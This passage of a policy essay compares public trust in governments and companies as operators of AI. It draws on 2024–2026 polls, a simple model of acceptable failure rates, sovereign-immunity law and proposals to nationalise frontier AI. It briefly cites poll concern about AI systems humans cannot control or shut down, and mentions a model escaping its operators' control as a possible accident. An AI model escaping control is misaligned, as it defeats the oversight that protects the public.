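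People can doubt the government and still want it to act. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Support for a government role in AI is therefore distinct from approval of the current president's performance.

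A similar difference in roles makes one popular comparison misleading. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of Americans in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The 8-point gap doesn't show that people would trust a company more than the government to run the same system, because Pew asked about the government as an overseer and about companies as developers and operators. A person could think the government is bad at writing rules for AI and still trust it more than a company to run a benefits system.

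### Trust that changes with the president

Pew Research Center's figures for the two parties show how quickly trust in the government can change. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares of Democrats and Republicans with little or no confidence in each body in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in 2026, under Donald Trump.

| Group | Government, 2024 | Companies, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2026 |
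|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 60% | 61% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 59% | 74% | 65% |
| All adults | 62% | 59% | 67% | 59% |

Democrats went from doubting companies more than the government, by 5 points, to doubting the government more, by 9 points. Republicans doubted the government more in both years. Overall, doubts about companies stayed at 59% because a rise among Democrats offset a fall among Republicans. Perhaps Democrats had come to see the AI companies as close to the administration, but the poll had no question about this.

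Two polls cannot show that the change of president caused the shift, but the case is stronger because the opposite happened when Biden replaced Trump. Fox News reported that between 2019 and 2021, the share of Republicans who thought the federal government had too much power rose from 69% to 82%, while the share of Democrats fell from 63% to 54%. The overall share rose only from 67% to 68%. Both times, people grew more suspicious of the government when the other party held the presidency.

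If acceptable failure rates follow trust in this way, a Democrat and a Republican could swap positions on a government-run AI system after an election, even if the system stayed the same. The national average might hardly move, especially as neither party has a clear lead on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. If a study measured the operator effect in only one presidential term, the direction it found for each party could be wrong for the next term.

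RAND's survey took place a few months into Trump's second term, and its published analysis of who chose which operator did not include respondents' political party. Some respondents who did not choose the US government may have decided against it because of the administration in office.

### Countries with high and low trust

Most of these surveys are American, and Americans have unusually little trust in their government on AI. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in early 2025 a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and was about two-thirds or more in Germany and South Africa. A different survey, from Stanford University's AI Index and reported by dev.ua, ranked the United States last among the countries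 it covered, with only 31% trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly.

The 31% figure depends on the survey. IT-Online reported that in Pew's 2025 data, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI, both above 31%. Trust levels are therefore hard to compare across surveys, but differences between countries within one survey are more reliable.

The seven-country experiment gives little support to the idea that people in high-trust countries prefer the government to companies. Indians and South Africans trust their countries to regulate AI but did not clearly prefer rules written by governments. Americans did prefer such rules, even though they doubt their government.

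This is probably because people choose between two institutions by comparing how much they trust each one. An Indian who trusts both the government and technology firms has little reason to choose one over the other, while an American who distrusts both may distrust firms slightly more. In the AIMS survey in the United States, people who trusted one of the two also tended to trust the other. Within the seven countries, people who trusted their government more did prefer government rules more strongly. Even people who highly trusted technology companies slightly preferred government rules.

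For people outside the countries that build frontier AI, "the government" may also mean a foreign government. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% of people in the 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A German who would accept an AI system run by the German government might prefer an American company to the American government.

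### From a preferred operator to an acceptable failure rate

The main surveys differ in the role they cover:

| Survey | What people judged | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | Confidence to develop AI | Developer | Universities 50%, military 49%, technology companies 44% |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Confidence to manage AI | Mainly overseer | Technology companies 41%, federal government 26% |
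| Sargent and colleagues | Whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" AI | Operator and overseer together | "None of the above" first, then the two partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette | Who should determine whether and how to develop AI | Decision to build | Scientific organisations and regulators ahead of companies |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Who should write the rules | Overseer | Governments ahead of firms by about 3 points |
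| Fox News | Greater threat to the country's future | None | Big Tech 52%, big government 47% |

None of these questions included a failure rate, so people who would accept very different levels of risk can give the same answer. Suppose three Americans name the US government as the operator they trust most. The first would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious accident from the government but only 1 in 10,000 from a company. The second would accept 1 in 10,000 from either, and prefers the government because she does not want a few firms to collect the profits. The third would not accept advanced AI from anyone and chose the government as the least bad option. Only the first would tolerate more risk from the government than from a company, but all three answers would count as support for public operation.

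A survey like RAND's could test this more directly by varying both the operator and the failure rate. For advanced AI, the operator could be a government laboratory or a company, and the yearly chance of a serious accident could be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. If 2,000 people were divided among the six versions, the margin of error on the difference between the two operators would be nearly 8 points at each level of risk, or a little over 4 points with all three levels combined. The seven-country experiment found a smaller effect, a 3-point preference for government rules. If the operator mattered about as much as who wrote the rules did there, the survey would need several times as many people to measure the difference well.

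## Whether different standards for the two operators are reasonable

If people do tolerate more errors from one operator than from the other, they may have good reasons, or they may be making a mistake. The argument that it is a mistake is that the harm is the same. A claimant who wrongly loses $10,000 in disability payments loses the same amount whether a state agency or a private insurer ran the software. If both systems wrongly reject 2 of every 100 valid claims, her chance of that loss is also the same. On this argument, she should accept both systems or refuse both, so D, the gap between the failure rates she accepts from a government and from a company, should be zero.

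This argument rests on the idea that either a public or a private body could in principle do any job, so the only question is which does it better. Volokh (2026) explains in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* that US courts take a similar approach to prisons, holding that inmates have the same constitutional rights whether the state or a company runs the prison.

A small model shows how much the argument settles. Suppose the claimant sees a benefit b in a system, such as faster decisions, and each percentage point of wrongful rejections counts against it by h. She may also have an objection c to the operator that would remain even if the system never made an error. She accepts the system as long as the benefit covers both, so her limit is

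F = (b − c) / h

If b is 6 and h is 2, her limit is 3% for the agency, to which she has no objection (c = 0), and 1% for the insurer, to which her objection is 4 (c = 4). Equal harm makes h the same for both operators, but c can still be above zero, and the true failure rate can still differ from the stated one.

### Incentives and hidden risk

Who operates a system can be evidence about errors that its stated error rate leaves out. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, whose book *The Privatized State* is reviewed by Volokh, gives the example of WorkOpts, a firm that states paid to provide welfare services. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs, while its parent company wanted an 8% profit. Its managers met the contracts' terms, but caseworkers had far less time for each person. A claimant could similarly suspect that an insurer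 keeps its official error rate at 2% while making the forms so tiresome that people with valid claims give up.

Volokh replies that a failure like this may only show that the government wrote a bad contract. A better contract could reward time spent with each person or penalise abandoned claims. Officials have reasons to hide errors too, since errors embarrass ministers.

This suspicion affects how risky the claimant thinks a system is, not the standard she holds it to, so it should disappear once an auditor she trusts has checked both systems. Such a check is quite feasible for common errors. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 valid claims and finds 20 wrongful rejections, the true rate of wrongful rejection is probably between about 1.2% and 3.1%.

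Rare disasters are much harder to audit. After ten years without a serious accident, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 accident-free years. When the record provides so little evidence, it is reasonable to consider what the operator gains by reporting a near miss or delaying a repair. Those incentives could be a reason to trust either operator less.

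### The chance to leave

Starr's theory predicts that people will tolerate fewer errors from an operator they cannot avoid, which is often the state. Whether they are right depends partly on what makes it wrong to expose someone to a risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes two views of when an AI that acts for a user harms her. On the instrumental view, it harms her if it causes a loss or creates an unreasonable chance of one. On the intrinsic view, it harms her if it acts on an attitude to risk that she does not endorse.

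The instrumental view supports treating the two claims systems equally, because they create the same chance of loss. On the intrinsic view, someone who picks an insurer after reading that it wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims has arguably agreed to that risk in exchange for a lower premium. Someone claiming from the government agency never made such a choice, so she has a reason to be stricter with the state.

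For the same reason, the stricter limit should also apply to a company that people did not choose, such as an insurer picked by an employer or a taxi firm whose car hits a bystander. It should also apply to a company that people cannot easily leave or avoid. Someone who chose her insurer may find, once she is ill, that no other will take her, and a dominant company can be as hard to avoid as a ministry. Audits do not remove this reason for treating operators differently, and publishing the results may even strengthen it, because people can then compare insurers before choosing one.

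### Acting in the public's name

A government can also answer that voters authorised it to run the system. Cordelli argues that people are free only if no private person's will decides what their rights are. A properly run democracy can settle those rights in the name of everyone, including the person claiming them, whereas privatisation makes them depend on the "merely unilateral will of private actors", a phrase Maffettone quotes in *The Privatized State*. The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel make a related argument about punishment and war in *The Case Against Privatization*. They argue that following the state's orders does not by itself make a company employee's act the state's own, so a private prison cannot express a community's condemnation of a crime.

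These objections belong in c because they would apply even to a company that never made an error. If c is greater than b, no failure rate is low enough to make the system acceptable.

Volokh doubts that any official can act in the name of people who disagree as deeply as Americans do. He also points out that Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies, which are designed to operate without close political control. If a public body can be legitimate without such control, it is hard to see why a contractor under close control could not be. The contract can give the government a right to intervene and hold the contractor to the same duties as government staff. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by public officials has legitimacy problems similar to those Cordelli finds in private provision.

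AI weakens the state's answer further. In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that an algorithm's decision cannot count as a public decision, because the public often cannot inspect it, take part in it or challenge it. They think this problem is structural and will remain as the technology matures. If they are right, an agency that lets software decide claims loses much of what was supposed to distinguish it from the insurer.

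Authorisation also has limits that are not specific to AI. A foreigner whom a military targeting system misidentifies has no vote in the country that runs it. Voters cannot approve a programme that their government keeps secret.

Even if voters approved the system, that does not mean they agreed to more mistakes. Dorfman and Harel think citizens have an additional reason to protest an injustice when public officials commit it, because the officials act in the citizens' name. By that reasoning, a citizen could be stricter with the agency because it represents her. Volokh is not persuaded, arguing that one sufficient reason to oppose an injustice is enough.

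### Who gains from the errors

In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), Israel's Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down a law that would have created the country's first privately run prison. Seven of the eight judges in the majority thought the fear of worse treatment was too uncertain to justify overturning the law. They objected to putting a company in charge of a prison at all, reasoning that only a public interest can justify taking away someone's liberty, and that a company that does so mainly for profit violates the inmate's rights however well it treats him.

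The same judges concluded that the law's main purpose was to save the state money, which shows that governments have financial motives too. Justice Levy dissented. He thought the state had exchanged its powers for powers of supervision, and he wanted to see how the prison worked before judging it. Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, criticises the majority for relying on assumptions about for-profit organisations rather than evidence.

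The profit objection is easier to assess for benefit claims, because the money can be counted. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 valid claims worth $10,000 each and wrongly rejects 2% of them. It keeps $20 million, or $18 million if a tenth of the rejected claimants appeal and win, and that money goes to its owners. An agency with the same error rate would save the same amount for the public budget. That seems fairer, although the public's saving would still come from people who were wrongly denied payments, and competition may force the insurer to pass some of its gain on to customers as lower premiums.

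If the law made both operators find every wrongful rejection and repay the money owed with interest, neither would gain from errors, and this part of the objection would no longer apply. The Israeli judges' objection would still apply, because it concerns the company's purpose in using force. It applies much less to a company that sorts post. O'Neill (2024), in *Public Provision in Democratic Societies*, defends public provision on grounds of equality and democracy but accepts the philosopher Joseph Heath's point that some privatisation is harmless.

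### Errors backed by force

The same navigation error can do more harm when it misdirects armed government agents than when it misdirects a courier, who would deliver a parcel to the wrong house. In 2017, FBI agents looking for suspected gang members followed a satellite navigation system to the wrong house near Atlanta. They broke down the door, set off a stun grenade and held members of a family at gunpoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025).

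The equal-harm argument itself supports a stricter limit for the agents, because their errors do more damage, which the model represents as a larger h. If b is 6 and c is zero, raising h from 2 to 6 lowers the acceptable failure rate from 3% to 1%.

But the stricter limit should apply to the use of force, whether by a government or a company. American law lets shopkeepers detain suspected shoplifters, as Volokh notes, and some companies run prisons, while a public library's book recommendation system doesn't force anyone to do anything. The appropriate limit can also vary within one agency. A wrongly rejected claim costs the claimant money whoever rejects it, but an agency that wrongly decides she owes a debt may be able to seize her tax refund, as Michigan's did, while an insurer would normally have to sue her first. She therefore has good reason to set a stricter limit for the agency's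 debt-recovery software than for its claims software. Equal compensation reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it, because money can't give back a year spent in prison.

### What a victim can recover

The same error also does more harm if the victim receives no compensation. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only if it consents. The US government consented broadly in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes it liable for its employees' wrongful acts much as a private person would be under the relevant state's law. The government pays thousands of people a total of nearly $1 billion under the Act each year, as Sisk (2025) reports in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*.

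The Act has wide exceptions. The United States Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims that arise from wartime combat or misrepresentation. So the foreigner who had no vote on a military AI system generally has no claim under the Act either. The section also excludes any claim based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion.

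In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers acts that involve judgement or choice and are based on public policy considerations. Day-to-day operations can qualify, but the Court gave careless driving as an example of an act that does not. Sisk argues that lower courts have since stretched the exception by accepting policy reasons that nobody had in mind at the time of the act.

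His most vivid case is about a goat. For four years, staff at Olympic National Park in Washington State knew that a 370-pound mountain goat was threatening hikers, and in 2010 it killed a man named Robert Boardman. When his widow sued, government lawyers produced a statement that visitors liked to see the goats. The park's own manual treated them as a non-native species that staff could eradicate if they endangered people. The government still won, because the appeal court required only that the decision be open to policy analysis, whether or not anyone had analysed it. Sisk counts 78 cases under this approach, of which the government won 69. (Those are disputes that reached a court, so the proportion does not describe claims that the government simply paid.)

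A federal agency that runs driverless buses might decide to tolerate one serious injury per million journeys because a safer system would cost too much. That decision weighs safety against public money, which is the kind of choice the exception protects, so someone injured as a result might have no claim against the government. If the injury happened because a mechanic forgot to connect a sensor, the injured person would probably have a claim, because that error looks more like careless driving.

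A legal maximum could change this. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception protects only acts that involve an element of choice. If a statute capped injuries at one per million journeys, the agency would have no discretion to exceed the cap, and a victim's claim should be easier to bring.

The courts have not settled how broadly the exception applies. In the Atlanta raid case, the Supreme Court let the family's suit continue in June 2025 but told a lower court to reconsider whether the exception applied. That court had dismissed the negligence claims because the agents had discretion over how to prepare. Many states have similar exceptions, which can also block claims by people harmed by a state agency.

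A company has no such immunity. If it runs the buses, an injured passenger can argue in court that one injury per million journeys was an unreasonably high rate. Companies can also be liable for some unusually dangerous activities even if they took every reasonable care. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the federal government cannot be held liable in this way. But a company may run out of money to pay its victims. Its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and in bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral are usually paid before victims.

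This limit matters most for disasters. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 million, because they cannot lose more than the company has. A safety measure that removed the danger for $20 million a year would be well worth it for the public, but the owners would lose money on it. A government running the same system could pay for the full harm, but the law may not require it to. Requiring companies to carry insurance and having governments consent to more kinds of lawsuits would bring the two closer together.

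For someone whose disability claim is rejected, a quick appeal and payment of the missing money matter more than a lawsuit for damages. Just Security lists the usual rights in decisions of this kind, including a hearing, an impartial judge and a decision on the merits. A person claiming from an agency may well be better protected than one claiming from an insurer, unless the insurer's contract or a statute provides the same rights.

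### Which reasons remain

| Reason | Stricter standard for | After trusted audits and equal remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to hide errors | Whichever operator gains more by hiding them | Vanishes for common errors, remains for rare disasters |
| No way to leave | Usually the state; also dominant companies and those that endanger bystanders | Remains |
| Democratic authorisation | Companies, where voters knowingly approved a public system | Remains, but weaker if AI makes the decisions |
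| Errors committed in citizens' name | The state | Remains |
| Profit from errors | Companies | Vanishes if the operator repays every gain |
| Private purpose in using force | Companies | Remains |
| Power to coerce | Usually the state; also private prisons and guards | Remains in part |
| Weak redress | The state where it is immune, companies that cannot pay | Vanishes |

Suppose the claimant knows that an auditor has confirmed a 2% error rate for both the agency and the insurer, and that both must repay whatever they wrongly withhold. She could still be stricter with the agency because she cannot leave it, or with the insurer because she thinks only a public body should decide who receives support. Either position is defensible, but neither implies a specific limit on errors. Such reasons could easily justify a limit of 2.5% for one operator and 2% for the other. A tenfold difference would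 be hard to defend if an error cost her the same amount and both operators corrected it equally fast, unless she objected to one of them so strongly that she would barely accept a perfect system from it.

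## Proposals for state-run frontier AI and the evidence that bears on them

Some politicians and writers want governments to take a larger part in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The worst failure of these models might happen only once, unlike errors in a disability claims system, which an auditor can count and the operator can compensate people for. Many of these politicians and writers talk about nationalising AI or giving it to the public, but their plans would give governments very different roles.

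### Who would own, build, run and oversee the models

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as MeriTalk reported. The commission used AGI to mean AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The program was the first of its 32 recommendations. It would be modeled on the secret Second World War project that developed the first nuclear bomb, according to The Washington Times (2024). The commission also stressed partnerships with companies, so private firms might use public money to build the system and perhaps run it.

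A multinational laboratory would share the work among governments. Its supporters usually have in mind CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member governments fund it jointly and have one vote each on its council, while its own staff run the machines. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. The publication rule would be hard to copy if a frontier model's details could help someone build a weapon. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* describes a related argument by Cecilia Rikap, who wants "international, democratic control" because data from the whole world went into the models. Governments have not yet set up such a laboratory to train frontier models.

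In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) propose an "AI Public Option". Federal or state institutions would develop and run their own models, and companies would keep theirs but would have to at least match the public ones to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built on public supercomputers. They admit that it does not seriously compete with the best private models on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency and respect for copyright.

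Two months later, Schneier and Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing that the two companies become public agencies if they failed financially. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Neither company has failed so far. Schneier and Sanders also call frontier AI "a glaring gap" in the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress manages, which suggests that Congress had not openly funded the commission's crash programme by August 2026.

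Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Congress on 18 June as S. 4825, would first change who owns AI companies. It would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of those with more than $200 million in annual sales, paid in shares to a public fund. The American Action Forum notes that the companies would have to issue new shares. A company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 for the fund to own half of it, because issuing 50 would give the fund only a third.

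Under the bill, the companies' managers would continue to build and run the models. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes and half the board seats, the commission could stop a model's release but could not order one by itself.

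Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that it will not pass this Congress, which ends in early January. The idea of public shares has wider support than the bill. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that companies would seed with donated shares. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes President Trump as saying that month that he and the senator "aren't that far apart" on the economics.

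| Proposal | Owner | Developer | Operator | Overseer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National crash programme | Not settled | Probably companies under contract | Government or contractors | The same government | Recommended in 2024; no open programme |
| Multinational laboratory | Member governments | The laboratory | The laboratory | A council of members | Proposal only |
| AI Public Option | Public bodies | Public bodies | Public bodies | Elected governments | Small public models abroad, such as Apertus |
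| Nationalised companies | US government | National laboratories | Laboratories and public utilities | Congress | Depends on the companies failing |
| Public stock fund | Half public, half private | Companies | Companies | Regulators, plus the fund's votes | Bill introduced; not expected to pass |

"Public AI" can be broader still. Lockwood's *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a set of notes on a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator position paper, quotes a definition that covers both publicly owned and operated infrastructure and utility-style regulation of private firms. A poll that asked about "public AI" in this sense would group people who want the government to run AI with those who want it to regulate private firms more strictly.

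### Profit and racing

Supporters of public operation argue that companies seeking profit will take risks that a public laboratory would not. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started their companies because they did not trust firms like Google to develop AI safely, and then came under the same market pressures. A public laboratory could refuse advertisers' money and aim at useful tools instead of AGI. It could also end what Schneier and Sanders see as a wasteful contest among companies to impress investors with ever larger models.

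The argument about profit is the stronger of the two, because public operation would remove the shareholders. It might not end the race. Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google and xAI in private hands, and Schneier and Sanders themselves say that open-source and Chinese rivals are only a few months behind. The 2024 commission wanted a public programme to race faster, and the Obsolete Newsletter criticised the commission for urging a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". A multinational laboratory could slow the race, but only if the countries most likely to win it joined.

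The US public seems to worry more about losing control of AI than about losing a race with China. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 46% of US adults were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, while 25% were very concerned about falling behind China. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties in Washington for outcompeting China, so politicians may be more willing than voters to accept risk for the sake of speed.

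### Power and competence

The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, objects that the senator's plan would hand the country's most influential companies to whoever is president. It says Trump has already taken direct stakes in some 20 companies, including Intel, in return for favourable policy decisions. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control from a free-market position and describes it as a demand that recurs with every major technology.

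Some socialists share the worry about who would be in charge. Jacobin's essay on democratising AI warns that nationalisation alone would deepen AI's harms under the current administration, and argues that the people most affected should make the decisions. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects to the technology itself as a tool for cheapening labour, and argues that it would remain one under public ownership. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead argues that the public should own AI because the public built it.

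The risk of concentrated power is also an argument against leaving AI to companies. A Democratic pollster who works on the Fox News poll attributed this year's swing against Big Tech to a fear that too much power now sits in institutions "largely outside of public accountability". Someone who fears concentrated power could therefore be stricter with either a government or a company, depending on whether they think elections or competition restrain power better.

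A more practical doubt is whether a state-run laboratory would be competent. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let those who object leave for private laboratories. If the best safety researchers left, the actual failure rate could rise even though nobody profited from taking risks. Supporters can reply that national laboratories have managed nuclear technology for decades. Still, employees who would lose shares that might be worth millions have a reason to leave, and Apertus shows how far a public model can trail the best private ones.

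A mild warning about expertise made no detectable difference in Schiff and colleagues' experiment, so it is uncertain how much the public would mind a less expert operator.

### What the two ownership polls asked

Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of a question about the senator's plan. One version, which 849 people saw, described an unnamed senator's plan to "require" AI companies to hand half of their shares to a publicly owned fund, and asked whether people were for or against it. Of this group, 21% strongly supported it and 48% somewhat supported it, for the total of 69% that news reports widely quoted. The other 841 people read the same text with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64% of them supported the proposal.

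Reports often attribute the 69% to all 1,690 respondents, but only half of them saw that version. The 5-point gap between the versions could also be due to chance, after allowing for Verasight's weighting of the sample. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48% when the senator was named, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). That drop is larger, but only a few hundred Republicans saw each version.

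The question didn't mention the board seats, the votes or any cost, and its four possible answers were all for or against. When Verasight asked the same people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a disputed model was safe, 56% chose an answer saying they were not familiar enough with the situation. Many of the 48% who "somewhat" supported the stock transfer might have chosen a similar answer if it had been available.

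TNW suggests that asking whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock affected the result, but the questionnaire used the milder word "require". TNW's broader point is still fair, because people often like the idea of redistribution more than its details.

The other poll came closer to asking about operation. Chance Phillips and the Center for Strategic Politics surveyed 683 Democratic voters for *Liberal Currents*, a political magazine (Phillips, 2026, *What Are Democrats Thinking?*). The questionnaire asked whether various industries "should be publicly owned and operated", wording that Reason's *39% of Democratic Voters Think Restaurant Industry "Should Be Publicly Owned* (2026) quotes for restaurants. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a supermajority for public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight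 majority for railways. For AI, it reports that "far more" people were in favour than against, so support could be well under half if many had no opinion.

The answers about other industries give some reason to interpret the results cautiously. About 39% of these voters wanted public restaurants, and conservative Democrats supported the idea more than progressives did. Perhaps some respondents took "publicly owned" to mean a company whose shares anyone can buy. Democrats who did want the state to run AI may also have been picturing a future Democratic government, because most Democrats have little confidence in the current government on AI.

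Neither poll included a failure rate or a question comparing the same risk under two operators, so neither measures D. Supporters of the stock transfer may simply want the money. The senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person in the country.

That money could change how much risk people accept. In the formula F = (b − c) / h, a dividend would increase the benefit, b. If b rises from 6 to 7 while the objection to the operator, c, is zero and the weight on each point of failure, h, is 2, a person's limit rises from 3% to 3.5%. The company still runs the system, so it would be a mistake to interpret this rise in an experiment as an effect of the operator rather than of ownership.

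### From frequent errors to rare catastrophes

The experiments that state a failure rate mostly describe frequent errors, such as one wrong visa decision in ten. The failures that worry people about frontier AI are closer to accidents that would kill thousands and have a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The British result, that people count private development against a visa system about as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in accuracy, can't be sensibly applied to probabilities that small.

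The ratio between the two limits may carry over instead, depending on what else changes. In this invented example, a person has no objection to the government (c = 0) and an objection of 4 to the company.

| System | b | h | Limit for the government | Limit for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims software | 6 | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Frontier AI with the same benefit | 6 | 600 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
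| Frontier AI with ten times the benefit | 60 | 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,700 |

She is three times as strict with the company in the first two rows, but only about 7% stricter in the last row, because the benefit there is much larger than her objection. Her objection could also grow if she minds private profit more when thousands of lives are at stake. So we could not infer D for frontier AI from even a perfect measurement of D for claims software.

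One reason for being stricter with the state is that people have no alternative to it. That reason is also weaker when the risk is a catastrophe, because an accident at a private laboratory could harm people who have never used its products.

People would also have to judge the operators without a useful safety record, so they would probably rely on what they already think of governments and companies. Who runs the system may therefore affect judgments of catastrophic risk more than it affects judgments in experiments that give a clear error rate. Which operator seems riskier would depend on each person's existing beliefs.

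Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalisation on the basis of this kind of risk and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. He attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model over harm to more than 50 people, which he reads as permission to kill or injure up to 50. But such a threshold specifies the size of a harm and not its probability, so it is not an acceptable failure rate, and a company can still be liable for harm to one person.

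### From familiar agencies to secret programmes

Participants in the experiments judged hospitals, benefit offices, visa systems and police forces, which most people know something about, whereas a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project might be secret and serve the military. Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey trusted the military about as much as universities to develop AI, but that was four years before ChatGPT, and the question did not mention any risk.

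More recent polls are less encouraging for such a programme. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' concerns about AI include its military use. The Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that voters were sceptical of multi-billion-dollar federal contracts with large technology companies for AI in areas such as law enforcement and immigration. More voters disapproved than approved of each government use of AI in the poll. If a crash programme relied on the same companies, the public might distrust both them and the government, although these voters may have objected more to the uses of AI than to the contracts.

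Secrecy makes it harder for people to judge whether a failure rate is acceptable. A claimant who is told that a system wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims can decide whether to accept it. If the government classifies its accident estimates, she has to decide whether to trust the government without them. Companies also withhold safety information, but a regulator can order them to publish it. In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents wanted companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems. An intelligence agency would have stronger legal grounds than a company for refusing to disclose such information.

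"Failure" is also harder to define for a military system. If a model helps an air force hit the target its commanders chose, they would count that as a success, even if most of the public thought the strike was wrong. An experiment would have to ask about accidents, such as a model escaping its operators' control, separately from deliberate misuse.

### When the state checks itself

In most of the surveys, people imagine a company running AI and a government checking it. About 81% of Verasight's respondents supported giving the federal government the power to block the release of a risky AI system. Nobody asked them whether they would still trust the government to use that power on a system it had built itself.

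Nationalisation changes both the operator and its relationship to the overseer, so D alone cannot predict how people will react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter accepts these yearly chances of a serious accident:

- 1 in 10,000 from a company that the government oversees
- 1 in 5,000 from a government laboratory that an independent body oversees
- 1 in 50,000 from a government laboratory that the same government oversees

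With independent oversight, she tolerates twice as much risk from the state as she does from the company. Without it, she tolerates a fifth as much. An experiment that described the laboratory's overseer as independent would find support for a state operator that the actual proposal might not have. (For a fair comparison of operators, the company would need an independent overseer too.)

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate regulator, largely because the two roles conflicted. But one part of a state can still check another. The Government Accountability Office criticised Medicare's AI pilot, although both are federal. Congress could question the head of a national AI laboratory in public, and courts could hear some complaints, though immunity would block others. These checks are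 likely to be weaker when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, or when the programme is secret.

Many voters do not trust the present government to oversee AI, a role it would keep under most of the proposals. In a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 36% trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI "in a way that protects the public", while 55% trusted it not a lot or not at all. Yet when Verasight asked about judging a model's safety, 30% of respondents trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. These results are compatible because a person can have little trust in the government and even less in a company that judges its own product. They suggest that people might also object to a state-run laboratory judging its own models.

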